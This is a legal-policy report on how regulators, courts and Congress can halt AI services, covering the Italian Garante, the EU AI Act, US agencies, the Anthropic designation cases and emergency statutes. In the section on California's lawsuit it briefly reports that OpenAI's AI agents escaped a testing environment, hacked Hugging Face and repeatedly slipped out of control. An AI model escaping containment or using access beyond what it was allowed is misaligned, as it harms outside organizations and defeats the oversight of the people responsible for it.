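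ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given Europeans a form for keeping their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. A company can build notices and forms in a few weeks, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to comply that quickly if the authority had objected to one of the model's capabilities.

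The investigation continued after the service came back. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) summarizes the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

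In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge held that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it imposed the fine, and she did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open, so the Garante should have handed the case over. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction and noted that other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

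This ruling narrows what the Garante could do in another emergency. When it stopped ChatGPT in 2023, no other European authority had the lead on OpenAI. Today it would have to leave the company to the Irish authority or use Article 66 of the GDPR, an exception that the judge mentioned but found irrelevant to the fine. Article 66 lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. The Garante could use it to stop a chatbot in Italy while the Irish authority investigated, but not to keep it off the market permanently.

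### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot had gained millions of users within days. It requested information on January 28, 2025, and the two companies behind the service replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

On January 30, 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, barred DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, effective on receipt of the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that the service was plainly available to Italians. The regulator also objected that the privacy policy was only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data, that DeepSeek stored the data in China, and that the company had no representative in the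 EU. Violating the order could bring criminal penalties as well as fines.

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, announced that it had blocked DeepSeek, but the web version kept running. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the violation, but it could not require them to block the site. Italian law lets officials demand such blocking for illegal betting and pirated football, but no similar law covered privacy violations.

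In December 2025 Italy's competition authority was treating DeepSeek as an ordinary consumer product, although another Italian regulator had ordered the service to stop handling Italians' data almost a year earlier. When the authority's officials opened DeepSeek's website on December 10, the chatbot answered them in Italian. The authority found that DeepSeek's promises to warn Italian users about false answers were adequate, and described the removal of the app as voluntary (AGCM, 2025).

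DeepSeek had no offices outside China, so no other European authority could claim the lead and the Garante kept full jurisdiction. The lack of European offices also left the Garante with little means of enforcing its order. OpenAI obeyed in 2023 because it wanted to do business in Europe, and that business later brought it under the Irish authority. The Garante therefore has the most legal power over companies without a European presence, which have the least reason to obey it.

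The authority has since used milder measures against the best-known chatbots. In January 2026 it warned people who use Grok, ChatGPT and similar services to make fake images of real people that they might be breaking the law. It had blocked one such service, Clothoff, the previous October. It was working with the Irish authority on services offered by X, the social network that provides Grok, according to Key4biz's *Deepfake*. In July it imposed a €158,000 fine on the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot that imitates celebrities and fictional characters, and gave the company another 120 days to improve its age checks, according to Il Post's *Il Garante della privacy ha multato il chatbot Character.AI* (2026).

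The closest parallels in 2026 to the ChatGPT order were in Indonesia and Malaysia, which temporarily blocked Grok in January after people used it to make sexualized images of others without their consent. Both governments could order internet providers to cut off a site, which the Garante could not do to DeepSeek. They restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards.

### The European Commission's power over models

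These orders stopped applications in one country. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, act on the models themselves. It can ask providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026.

The Commission would normally work up to such a request:

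1. **Information.** Under Article 91, it can demand documents from the provider.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access to the model for this purpose.
3. **Dialogue.** It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any promises to reduce a risk legally binding and close the matter.
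4. **Request.** It can ask the provider to comply with the act, to reduce the risk, or to take the model off the market.

Some of these steps are optional. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this clause would let the Commission request a model's withdrawal without testing it first. However, EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so a withdrawal on thin evidence would be risky. The provider ordinarily gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases.

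Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the fine could be billions of euros. A company with little revenue or no assets in Europe might risk not complying, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

The provider of a hosted model could comply with a request under Article 93 by blocking connections from the EU, and the model would keep running everywhere else. Recalling an open-weight model would end the publisher's distribution in Europe but leave downloaded copies in place. No Article 93 request appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months after the Commission gained the power to enforce such requests. The Commission has the clearest legal route to withdrawing a general-purpose model, but nobody knows how quickly it would act.

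### What American agencies can stop

U.S. federal agencies have comparable powers over particular products. The power to ground aircraft is the fastest, and the table covers three others.

| Agency | What it can stop | How it acts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Sales of vehicles with a safety defect | Investigates, hears the manufacturer, then orders a recall and free repair | Cannot order owners to stop driving |
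| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including software | Orders distribution and use to stop at once, then offers a hearing within ten days and may order a recall | Covers only products with a medical purpose |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Trading in a company's shares | Suspends trading for up to ten business days without a hearing | Stops the trading, not the software behind it |

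A vehicle recall usually means a repair. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. It fixed most of them by sending new software over the internet, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, since an agency order requires an investigation that can take months or years.

The FDA's power is closer to a shutdown order. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can tell hospitals to stop using the device immediately. It could do this to an AI program that misses tumors on X-rays. A general chatbot is ordinarily not a medical device, even if people ask it about their symptoms, because its maker does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment.

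The SEC can suspend trading in a stock when it judges that the public interest requires it, but it cannot keep renewing the suspension. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency after it had suspended trading in one company's shares for more than a year through a series of ten-day orders. Even a same-day suspension could come too late for automated trading. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Exchanges now rely on automatic halts, which pause the whole stock market for 15 minutes if prices fall 7 percent in a day.

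All three agencies could act against an AI system used in their field, but none could order a developer to withdraw the underlying model from all users. If the same model drove cars, read X-rays and traded shares, each agency would see only the part of the problem in its own field.

### Suing for an injunction

Where no regulator has such a power, a state can ask a judge for an injunction. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by its AI agents, which had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

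The suit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organizations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint relies on OpenAI's report to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

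OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson pointed to stronger safeguards and the detailed reports it had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up related profits and pay $2,500 for each violation. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The reported demands do not include taking a model offline. Several states had already sued over harm to ChatGPT users, including Florida, whose June 1 suit also asks for an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Florida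 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

One advantage of a lawsuit over the regulators' powers is that a court can regulate what OpenAI does inside its own laboratories. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so withdrawing a public product would not have prevented the attack.

Lawsuits are slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a court still had to rule on his claims. He could ask for a preliminary injunction, which California law makes easier for governments to get. Under a 1983 California Supreme Court decision, if a government will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

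Even so, an earlier case under the same law took months. In May 2020 the state and three cities sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as independent contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, and an appeals court upheld it in October but kept it on hold. In November voters passed a company-funded ballot measure that let Uber and Lyft keep treating drivers as contractors, and the injunction never took effect.

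The week Bonta sued OpenAI, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that included letting state officials order an immediate shutdown themselves, according to CalMatters.

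## How quickly courts have blocked emergency orders

In California's suit against OpenAI, the state has to persuade a judge before the company must change anything. An emergency order puts that burden on the company, which has to obey at once and then ask a judge to suspend the order. American judges have taken between one day and eight months to suspend such orders. Their rulings often had no immediate effect because the same judge or a higher court put them on hold.

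### From the order to the injunction

A challenger first needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the order caused and that a court could remedy. Disagreeing with the order is not enough. A developer told to shut down its model clearly has standing. Customers can have it too, as the TikTok creators did. So can a state that loses money because of the order, and Florida had standing on that basis in the cruise ship case.

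The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can grant one without hearing from the government if the harm would occur before the government could respond, but the order ordinarily lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. The steel companies asked for one on the first day of Truman's seizure. One judge refused, but another granted them an injunction three weeks later.

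A preliminary injunction takes longer because both sides submit evidence and arguments. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it will probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm while it waits, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. When the government is the defendant, judges usually consider the last two together. In *Winter*, environmental groups said that Navy sonar training was injuring whales. The Supreme Court let the training continue because it gave more weight to the admirals' account of the threat from submarines than to the possible harm to whales. It did not decide whether the groups were right about the law. A developer with a good legal argument could therefore lose a request for a preliminary injunction if officials testified that its model was helping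 attackers.

Either side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, unlike most early rulings. The government can also ask the appeals court, and then the Supreme Court, for a stay, which would put the emergency order back into effect during the appeal. The test for a stay resembles the test for an injunction, but the government must now show that it will probably win.

### Whom an injunction protects

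Until 2025, a single trial judge could block a federal policy for the whole country. Three judges did this to President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to limit the practice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that in 1789 Congress gave federal courts only the kinds of remedies that English courts of equity used at the time, which did not include orders protecting everybody. A judge may therefore give complete relief to the people who sued, but normally no more. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could keep enforcing an unlawful policy against everyone who had not sued.

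*CASA* left courts several ways to block an order for everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency actions. The justices did not decide whether this allows a judge to cancel an action nationwide, and judges have continued to do so. People can also sue as a class, and within two weeks of *CASA* a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a class of affected children. Some statutes send challenges directly to an appeals court, which can suspend the whole rule, as one did with the workplace vaccination standard.

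If a developer sued over a shutdown, *CASA* would hardly limit the relief, because giving the developer complete relief means letting it serve all its customers. A customer suing alone would probably get narrower relief. Unlike the TikTok creators, a company that drafts legal documents with a model does not need anyone else to have access, so a judge could order the government to let the provider serve that one company.

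### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The litigation over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic went through most of these steps, in two courts that reached opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the background. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. When the Pentagon asked that autumn for a contract without usage limits, Anthropic agreed to drop all except those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

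Amodei publicly rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ultimatum on February 26, 2026. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it.

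The paperwork came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar risks from "any person" and lets an agency act before hearing from the company if national security is urgently at stake. Challenges under section 4713 go to the federal appeals court in Washington, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco, which challenged the section 3252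 designation and the two posts.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin scheduled a video conference for the day after Anthropic sued and granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days into the case. She wrote that the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company, as Tillman (2026) reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Lin delayed it for seven days to let the government seek an emergency stay. The government appealed on April 2 but did not request an emergency stay, and the appeals court later put the appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

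Lin made her final ruling on August 27. She had to decide three questions on Anthropic's claim of retaliation for speech: whether the company had engaged in protected speech, whether the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that negotiating a contract is not speech and that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly.

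Lin rejected both arguments. Anthropic had debated surveillance and autonomous weapons in public, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked its rhetoric and ideology in their posts. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and officials raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute reached the press. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied mainly on its loss of trust in the company. Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, but Lin held that it was exercising sovereign power here, and that Anthropic would have won under the more lenient test too.

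Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, because the risk of error was serious and the government had not shown any urgency. The designation also violated section 3252, which required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The record contained no discussion of such measures. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors, which Lin did not consider harmless. She found no basis in the statute for Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

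Lin set aside the designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the actions that agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she also refused to delay the ruling for seven days. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and its claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

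In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the appeals court on March 11 to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. Three judges refused on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during the conflict with Iran, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

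On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it, whatever the developer's motive, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system built on Claude would fail when needed. He found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic its reasons and letting the company contest them afterwards. On free speech, he concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

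Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

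The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter vital technology endangers operations even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is the government's best point. It supports excluding Claude from weapons systems, but it does not explain why a company that makes army uniforms should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The two courts were partly judging different measures, and a contract dispute explains the narrower one much better. The courts still disagreed about motive. Michael's memorandum cited both the contract dispute and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

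Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by November 20.

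The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was still pending in October, and no appeal of her August judgment had been reported. Meanwhile, defense contractors must not use Claude in work that the section 4713 designation covers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to put contractors at risk.

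### Eleven orders compared

Times in the table run from the day officials issued each order. "First blocked" means the first ruling that would have stopped the order nationwide, even if a court put that ruling on hold. An earlier Texas ruling against the eviction moratorium doesn't count, for example, because it covered only the landlords who sued.

| Order | Issued | First blocked | Finally decided | Outcome |
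|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | April 30, 1952 (22 days) | June 2, 1952 (55 days) | Struck down |
| Offshore drilling moratorium | May 28, 2010 | June 22, 2010 (25 days) | No final ruling on its legality | Interior Department replaced it in July and lifted the replacement in October |
| 737 MAX grounding | March 13, 2019 | Never | Never | FAA lifted it after 616 days |
| WeChat ban | August 6, 2020 | September 19, 2020 (44 days) | Never | Biden revoked it in June 2021 |
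| TikTok ban | August 6, 2020 | September 27, 2020 (52 days) | Never | Biden revoked it in June 2021 |
| Eviction moratorium | September 4, 2020 | May 5, 2021 (243 days) | August 26, 2021 (356 days) | Ended by the Supreme Court |
| Workplace vaccination rule | November 5, 2021 | November 6, 2021 (1 day) | January 13, 2022 (69 days) | Stayed by the Supreme Court, then withdrawn |
| IEEPA tariffs | February 1, 2025 | May 28, 2025 (116 days) | February 20, 2026 (384 days) | Struck down |
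| Anthropic: ban and section 3252 designation | February 27, 2026 | March 26, 2026 (27 days) | August 27, 2026 (181 days), trial court | Mostly struck down |
| Anthropic: section 4713 designation | March 3, 2026 | Never | September 25, 2026 (206 days), rehearing request pending | Upheld |
| Export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | Never | Never | Commerce lifted it after 18 days |

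Courts blocked eight of the eleven orders at least briefly, four of them within four weeks. Much of the difference in speed came from how soon someone sued. Businesses challenged the vaccination rule immediately, but the landlords who won in May 2021 did not sue until November 2020.

In four of the eight cases, the first ruling did not stop the order for long. Courts put the rulings against the steel seizure, the eviction moratorium and the tariffs on hold almost at once, so those measures continued until the Supreme Court ruled. The first stay of the vaccination rule lasted six weeks. The injunction against the drilling moratorium held, but the Interior Secretary issued a new moratorium within three weeks. An agency can issue a new order whenever a judge objects to its reasons for the first one but not to its power to issue it.

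The two app bans and the vaccination rule each had a future start date, and all three reached a judge before their main requirements took effect. Judges blocked the WeChat prohibitions one day after the Commerce Department published them, and the first TikTok prohibition after nine days. The export letter gave Anthropic about 90 minutes' notice. A developer in that position would probably be offline for days, and possibly weeks, before any judge could rule. An official who fears an injunction therefore has a reason to give little notice, even when the danger would allow more.

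The table can't be used to estimate how often an AI shutdown would fail in court, because it lists famous orders, which are mostly famous because someone challenged them. The FAA has issued many emergency directives that nobody challenged, and including them would make court intervention look much rarer. The cases also span 74 years and very different statutes. The 737 MAX is the closest example of officials stopping a product because it had killed people, and no court enjoined its grounding.

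### What a developer or customer would argue

The best claim against an emergency order would usually be that it exceeds the official's statutory authority, since an official has only the power that Congress granted. The legal question would depend on the statute. Under IEEPA, it could be whether a model's answers are informational materials. Under export controls, it could be whether using a hosted model is an export, and under the DPA, whether switching off one customer counts as allocating a scarce resource. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency.

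The government would answer that Congress wrote emergency statutes broadly on purpose, an argument the Washington court accepted for the word "manipulate". The government would also ask judges to defer to its findings of fact. Orders under export-control law would be much harder to challenge, because they are exempt from ordinary judicial review.

Under the major questions doctrine, a developer would argue that Congress has never clearly authorized the executive to make a decision of such vast economic importance as closing a service with hundreds of millions of users. The government would reply that the order covers one company's model for a short time, while competitors keep operating. It would also cite Justice Kavanaugh's view that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs and national security. The developer's claim would be weak against an order like the June letter and fairly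 strong against one that closed every powerful model, though an emergency might require such an order.

**Free speech.** A developer could claim that the order suppresses speech by the company and its users. Even if a model's output is protected speech, the government could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court assumed that the TikTok statute raised First Amendment issues but upheld it because Congress's concern about data collection was unrelated to the videos' content. The government could also cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place. These cases would help the government defend an order based only on evidence of cyberattacks, as would Judge Nichols's reading of the Berman Amendment.

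A developer could separately argue that an order was retaliation, which depends on what officials say. According to a Cato Institute essay, Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the administration would likely use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". A developer that had criticized the administration would quote him in its complaint. The government would have to show that it would have issued the same order anyway, which is easier with test results from before the dispute.

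The essay also argues that a company cannot turn to the courts if the government never publishes its reasons. That goes too far, since Anthropic sued before it obtained the internal record. The emails in that record hurt the government's case, and Lin said in July that the record had "gotten worse" for the government, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The argument is stronger under export-control law, where a challenger may be unable to obtain an administrative record at all.

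The Fifth Amendment's due process clause normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes property or liberty. The government would argue that in an emergency it may act first and hold a hearing promptly afterwards, as it may with dangerous mines. Lin accepted that urgency can matter but found none. The Washington court was satisfied with a later opportunity to respond.

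Even then, the government must tell the company enough to defend itself. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. A shutdown order that gave reasons and provided a hearing within days would probably survive this claim. The June letter described no evidence, and a court might well have found it inadequate if the restrictions had lasted. Customers would have a harder time making this argument, because the government often does not owe a hearing to third parties it harms indirectly.

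**Compensation.** The Fifth Amendment also requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. A claim for compensation would rarely stop a shutdown, because a company that can sue for money afterwards generally can't block the taking. When a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The government would cite the gold mine and Virginia cedar tree cases. It could also cite *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

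The developer's claim would be much stronger if officials took something for the government's own use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognized that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay for taking them. Secret model weights would probably qualify, so an order to hand them over to a federal laboratory could cost the Treasury far more than an order to stop running them.

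## How Congress passes, ratifies and ends emergency measures

Congress can change the law behind an emergency order, whereas a court can only decide whether the order fits that law. In March 1933 Congress changed the law in a single day to approve the nationwide bank shutdown that President Franklin Roosevelt had ordered on doubtful authority. Its law on TikTok took much longer to pass and then went unenforced for a year. Congress has never ended a national emergency over a President's objection.

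### The bank closure of March 1933

When Roosevelt took office on March 4, 1933, every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) traces the panic to Michigan, whose governor closed the state's banks on February 14 to save one in Detroit. People elsewhere concluded their own banks were unsafe. Between February 8 and March 8, cash held by the public grew by about a third, or $1.78 billion.

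At 1 a.m. on March 6, Roosevelt signed a proclamation that suspended all banking through March 9. He relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the President regulate foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold and currency. Roosevelt (1933), in *Proclamations*, quoted the section but replaced the end of the sentence with asterisks. The missing words covered transfers of credit but exempted credit used wholly within the United States, which made up most of the credit a local bank handled. It was also unclear whether a wartime act gave him this power in peacetime. President Herbert Hoover had considered using the same section in his last days in office, but wanted Roosevelt's agreement first and didn't get it.

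Roosevelt had called Congress into special session for noon on March 9, the last day of the closure. The House elected a Speaker and swore in its members, but it had not yet adopted any rules when the majority leader, Joseph Byrns, asked for unanimous consent to take up a banking bill with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments. One objection could have delayed the bill past that night. Bertrand Snell, the Republican leader, said that as far as he knew the bill was not even in print. He supported the request anyway because "the house is burning down", according to the Congressional Record (1933). The House passed the bill without a recorded vote, and the Senate passed it 73–7. Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that evening, according to Time.

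The first section of the Emergency Banking Act, printed in U.S. Congress' *Public Laws of the Seventy-Third Congress of the United States of America* (1933), "approved and confirmed" everything the President and the Treasury Secretary had done under section 5(b) since March 4. The second section widened 5(b) to cover any national emergency the President declared, as well as transfers of credit by banks. Roosevelt extended the bank closure the day the Act passed, now citing the amended law. Banks began to reopen on March 13.

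This kind of approval after the fact usually settles whether the executive had authority to act. In *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that Congress may ratify an official act that it could have authorized beforehand. A bank that sued after March 9, 1933, would have had little basis for arguing that the Trading with the Enemy Act did not authorize its closure.

Congress could move this fast partly because the bill already existed. Treasury officials had prepared it under Hoover, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The deadline also helped, since the closure was about to expire and no one knew what would happen if the banks simply reopened. Above all, the banks had little reason to resist, because they were already closed and the bill offered sound ones a way to reopen with emergency currency behind them. Seven senators voted against the bill,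 but none used the Senate's right of unlimited debate to delay it.

The case is therefore weaker evidence for a fast legislative shutdown than it first appears. Roosevelt closed the banks, and Congress passed a law that let them reopen. Congress passed no law supporting President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. An official who shut down an AI service on a doubtful reading of an old statute would be gambling that Congress would ratify the action, as it did in 1933, while the developer and its customers lobbied against it.

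### The TikTok law

The Berman Amendment, which defeated the 2020 TikTok orders, limits only the President, so Congress was free to pass a new law, but it took more than three years to do so. A broader Senate bill of 2023, the RESTRICT Act, would have given the Commerce Department more power over foreign technology generally. It stalled after critics in both parties objected to its reach. In March 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in the House that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it.

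| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 5, 2024 | Bill introduced in the House |
| March 7 | House committee approves it, 50–0 |
| March 13 | House passes it, 352–65 |
| April 20 | House passes a revised version as part of a foreign-aid package, 360–58 |
| April 23 | Senate passes the package, 79–18 |
| April 24 | President Biden signs it |
| December 6 | Federal appeals court in Washington upholds the law |
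| January 17, 2025 | Supreme Court upholds it |
| January 19 | Law takes effect |
| January 20 | President Trump orders the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days |

The TikTok bill passed the House in eight days, but its sponsors had already worked on the text for months. TikTok's lobbying in the House backfired. On the day of the committee vote, the app showed users a message urging them to call their representatives. The calls overwhelmed some offices, and several members took them as proof of the influence they were worried about.

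The TikTok bill met more resistance in the Senate, where it went to the Commerce Committee. The chair, Maria Cantwell, had not committed to it, and the committee never voted. House leaders bypassed her committee by attaching a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that most senators wanted to pass. Cantwell had asked for a longer deadline, and she supported the revision after it gave ByteDance 270 days to sell instead of about six months. Because senators voted on the whole package, the 79–18 result does not show how many would have voted for a TikTok bill on its own.

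Biden signed the TikTok law 50 days after the bill's introduction, and it took effect 270 days later. That would be far too slow in an emergency, although Congress could have set a shorter deadline. In return for the delay, the government got a law that the Supreme Court upheld without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland*. In 2020 TikTok had argued that the government exceeded a statute, but now it could argue only that the law violated the Constitution.

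### A law the President did not enforce

TikTok shut down its US service late on January 18, 2025, and restored it the next day after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to protect the companies that kept it running. The statute allowed the President one extension of up to 90 days if he certified to Congress that a sale was well under way and that binding agreements were in place. Trump made no such certification. He instead told the Attorney General not to enforce the law, and renewed the instruction in April, June and September.

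Apple and Google were more cautious than the President because they faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user, which a later administration might have tried to collect. They kept TikTok out of their American app stores until February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. The law kept new users from downloading the app for almost four weeks, although nobody was enforcing it.

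In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance moved the American business to a joint venture with investors including Oracle, keeping a stake of just under 20 percent. Congress got much of what it had asked for, but the President chose the terms.

Nobody could have forced him to act sooner. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, and courts rarely review an official's decision not to enforce a statute, under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The executive can therefore block a law by not enforcing it, even after the bill has passed every other veto point. An AI developer on good terms with the White House could survive a shutdown law in the same way. Congress could reduce this risk by letting someone else, such as a state attorney general, sue to enforce the law.

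### Ending an emergency

The emergency declared over the 1933 bank panic was still in force in the early 1970s, when a Senate committee set out to study what it thought was the only declared emergency still in force and found four. The committee's work led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). In 1977 the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) took over the peacetime role of section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act.

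The 1976 act gives Congress a fast track for ending an emergency. Once a member introduces a joint resolution, a committee has 15 calendar days to report it and the chamber has three more to vote. The other chamber then gets the same time. If both chambers use all their time, the process takes about five weeks. Each chamber can pass the resolution by a simple majority, but the fast track does not cover a vote to override a presidential veto.

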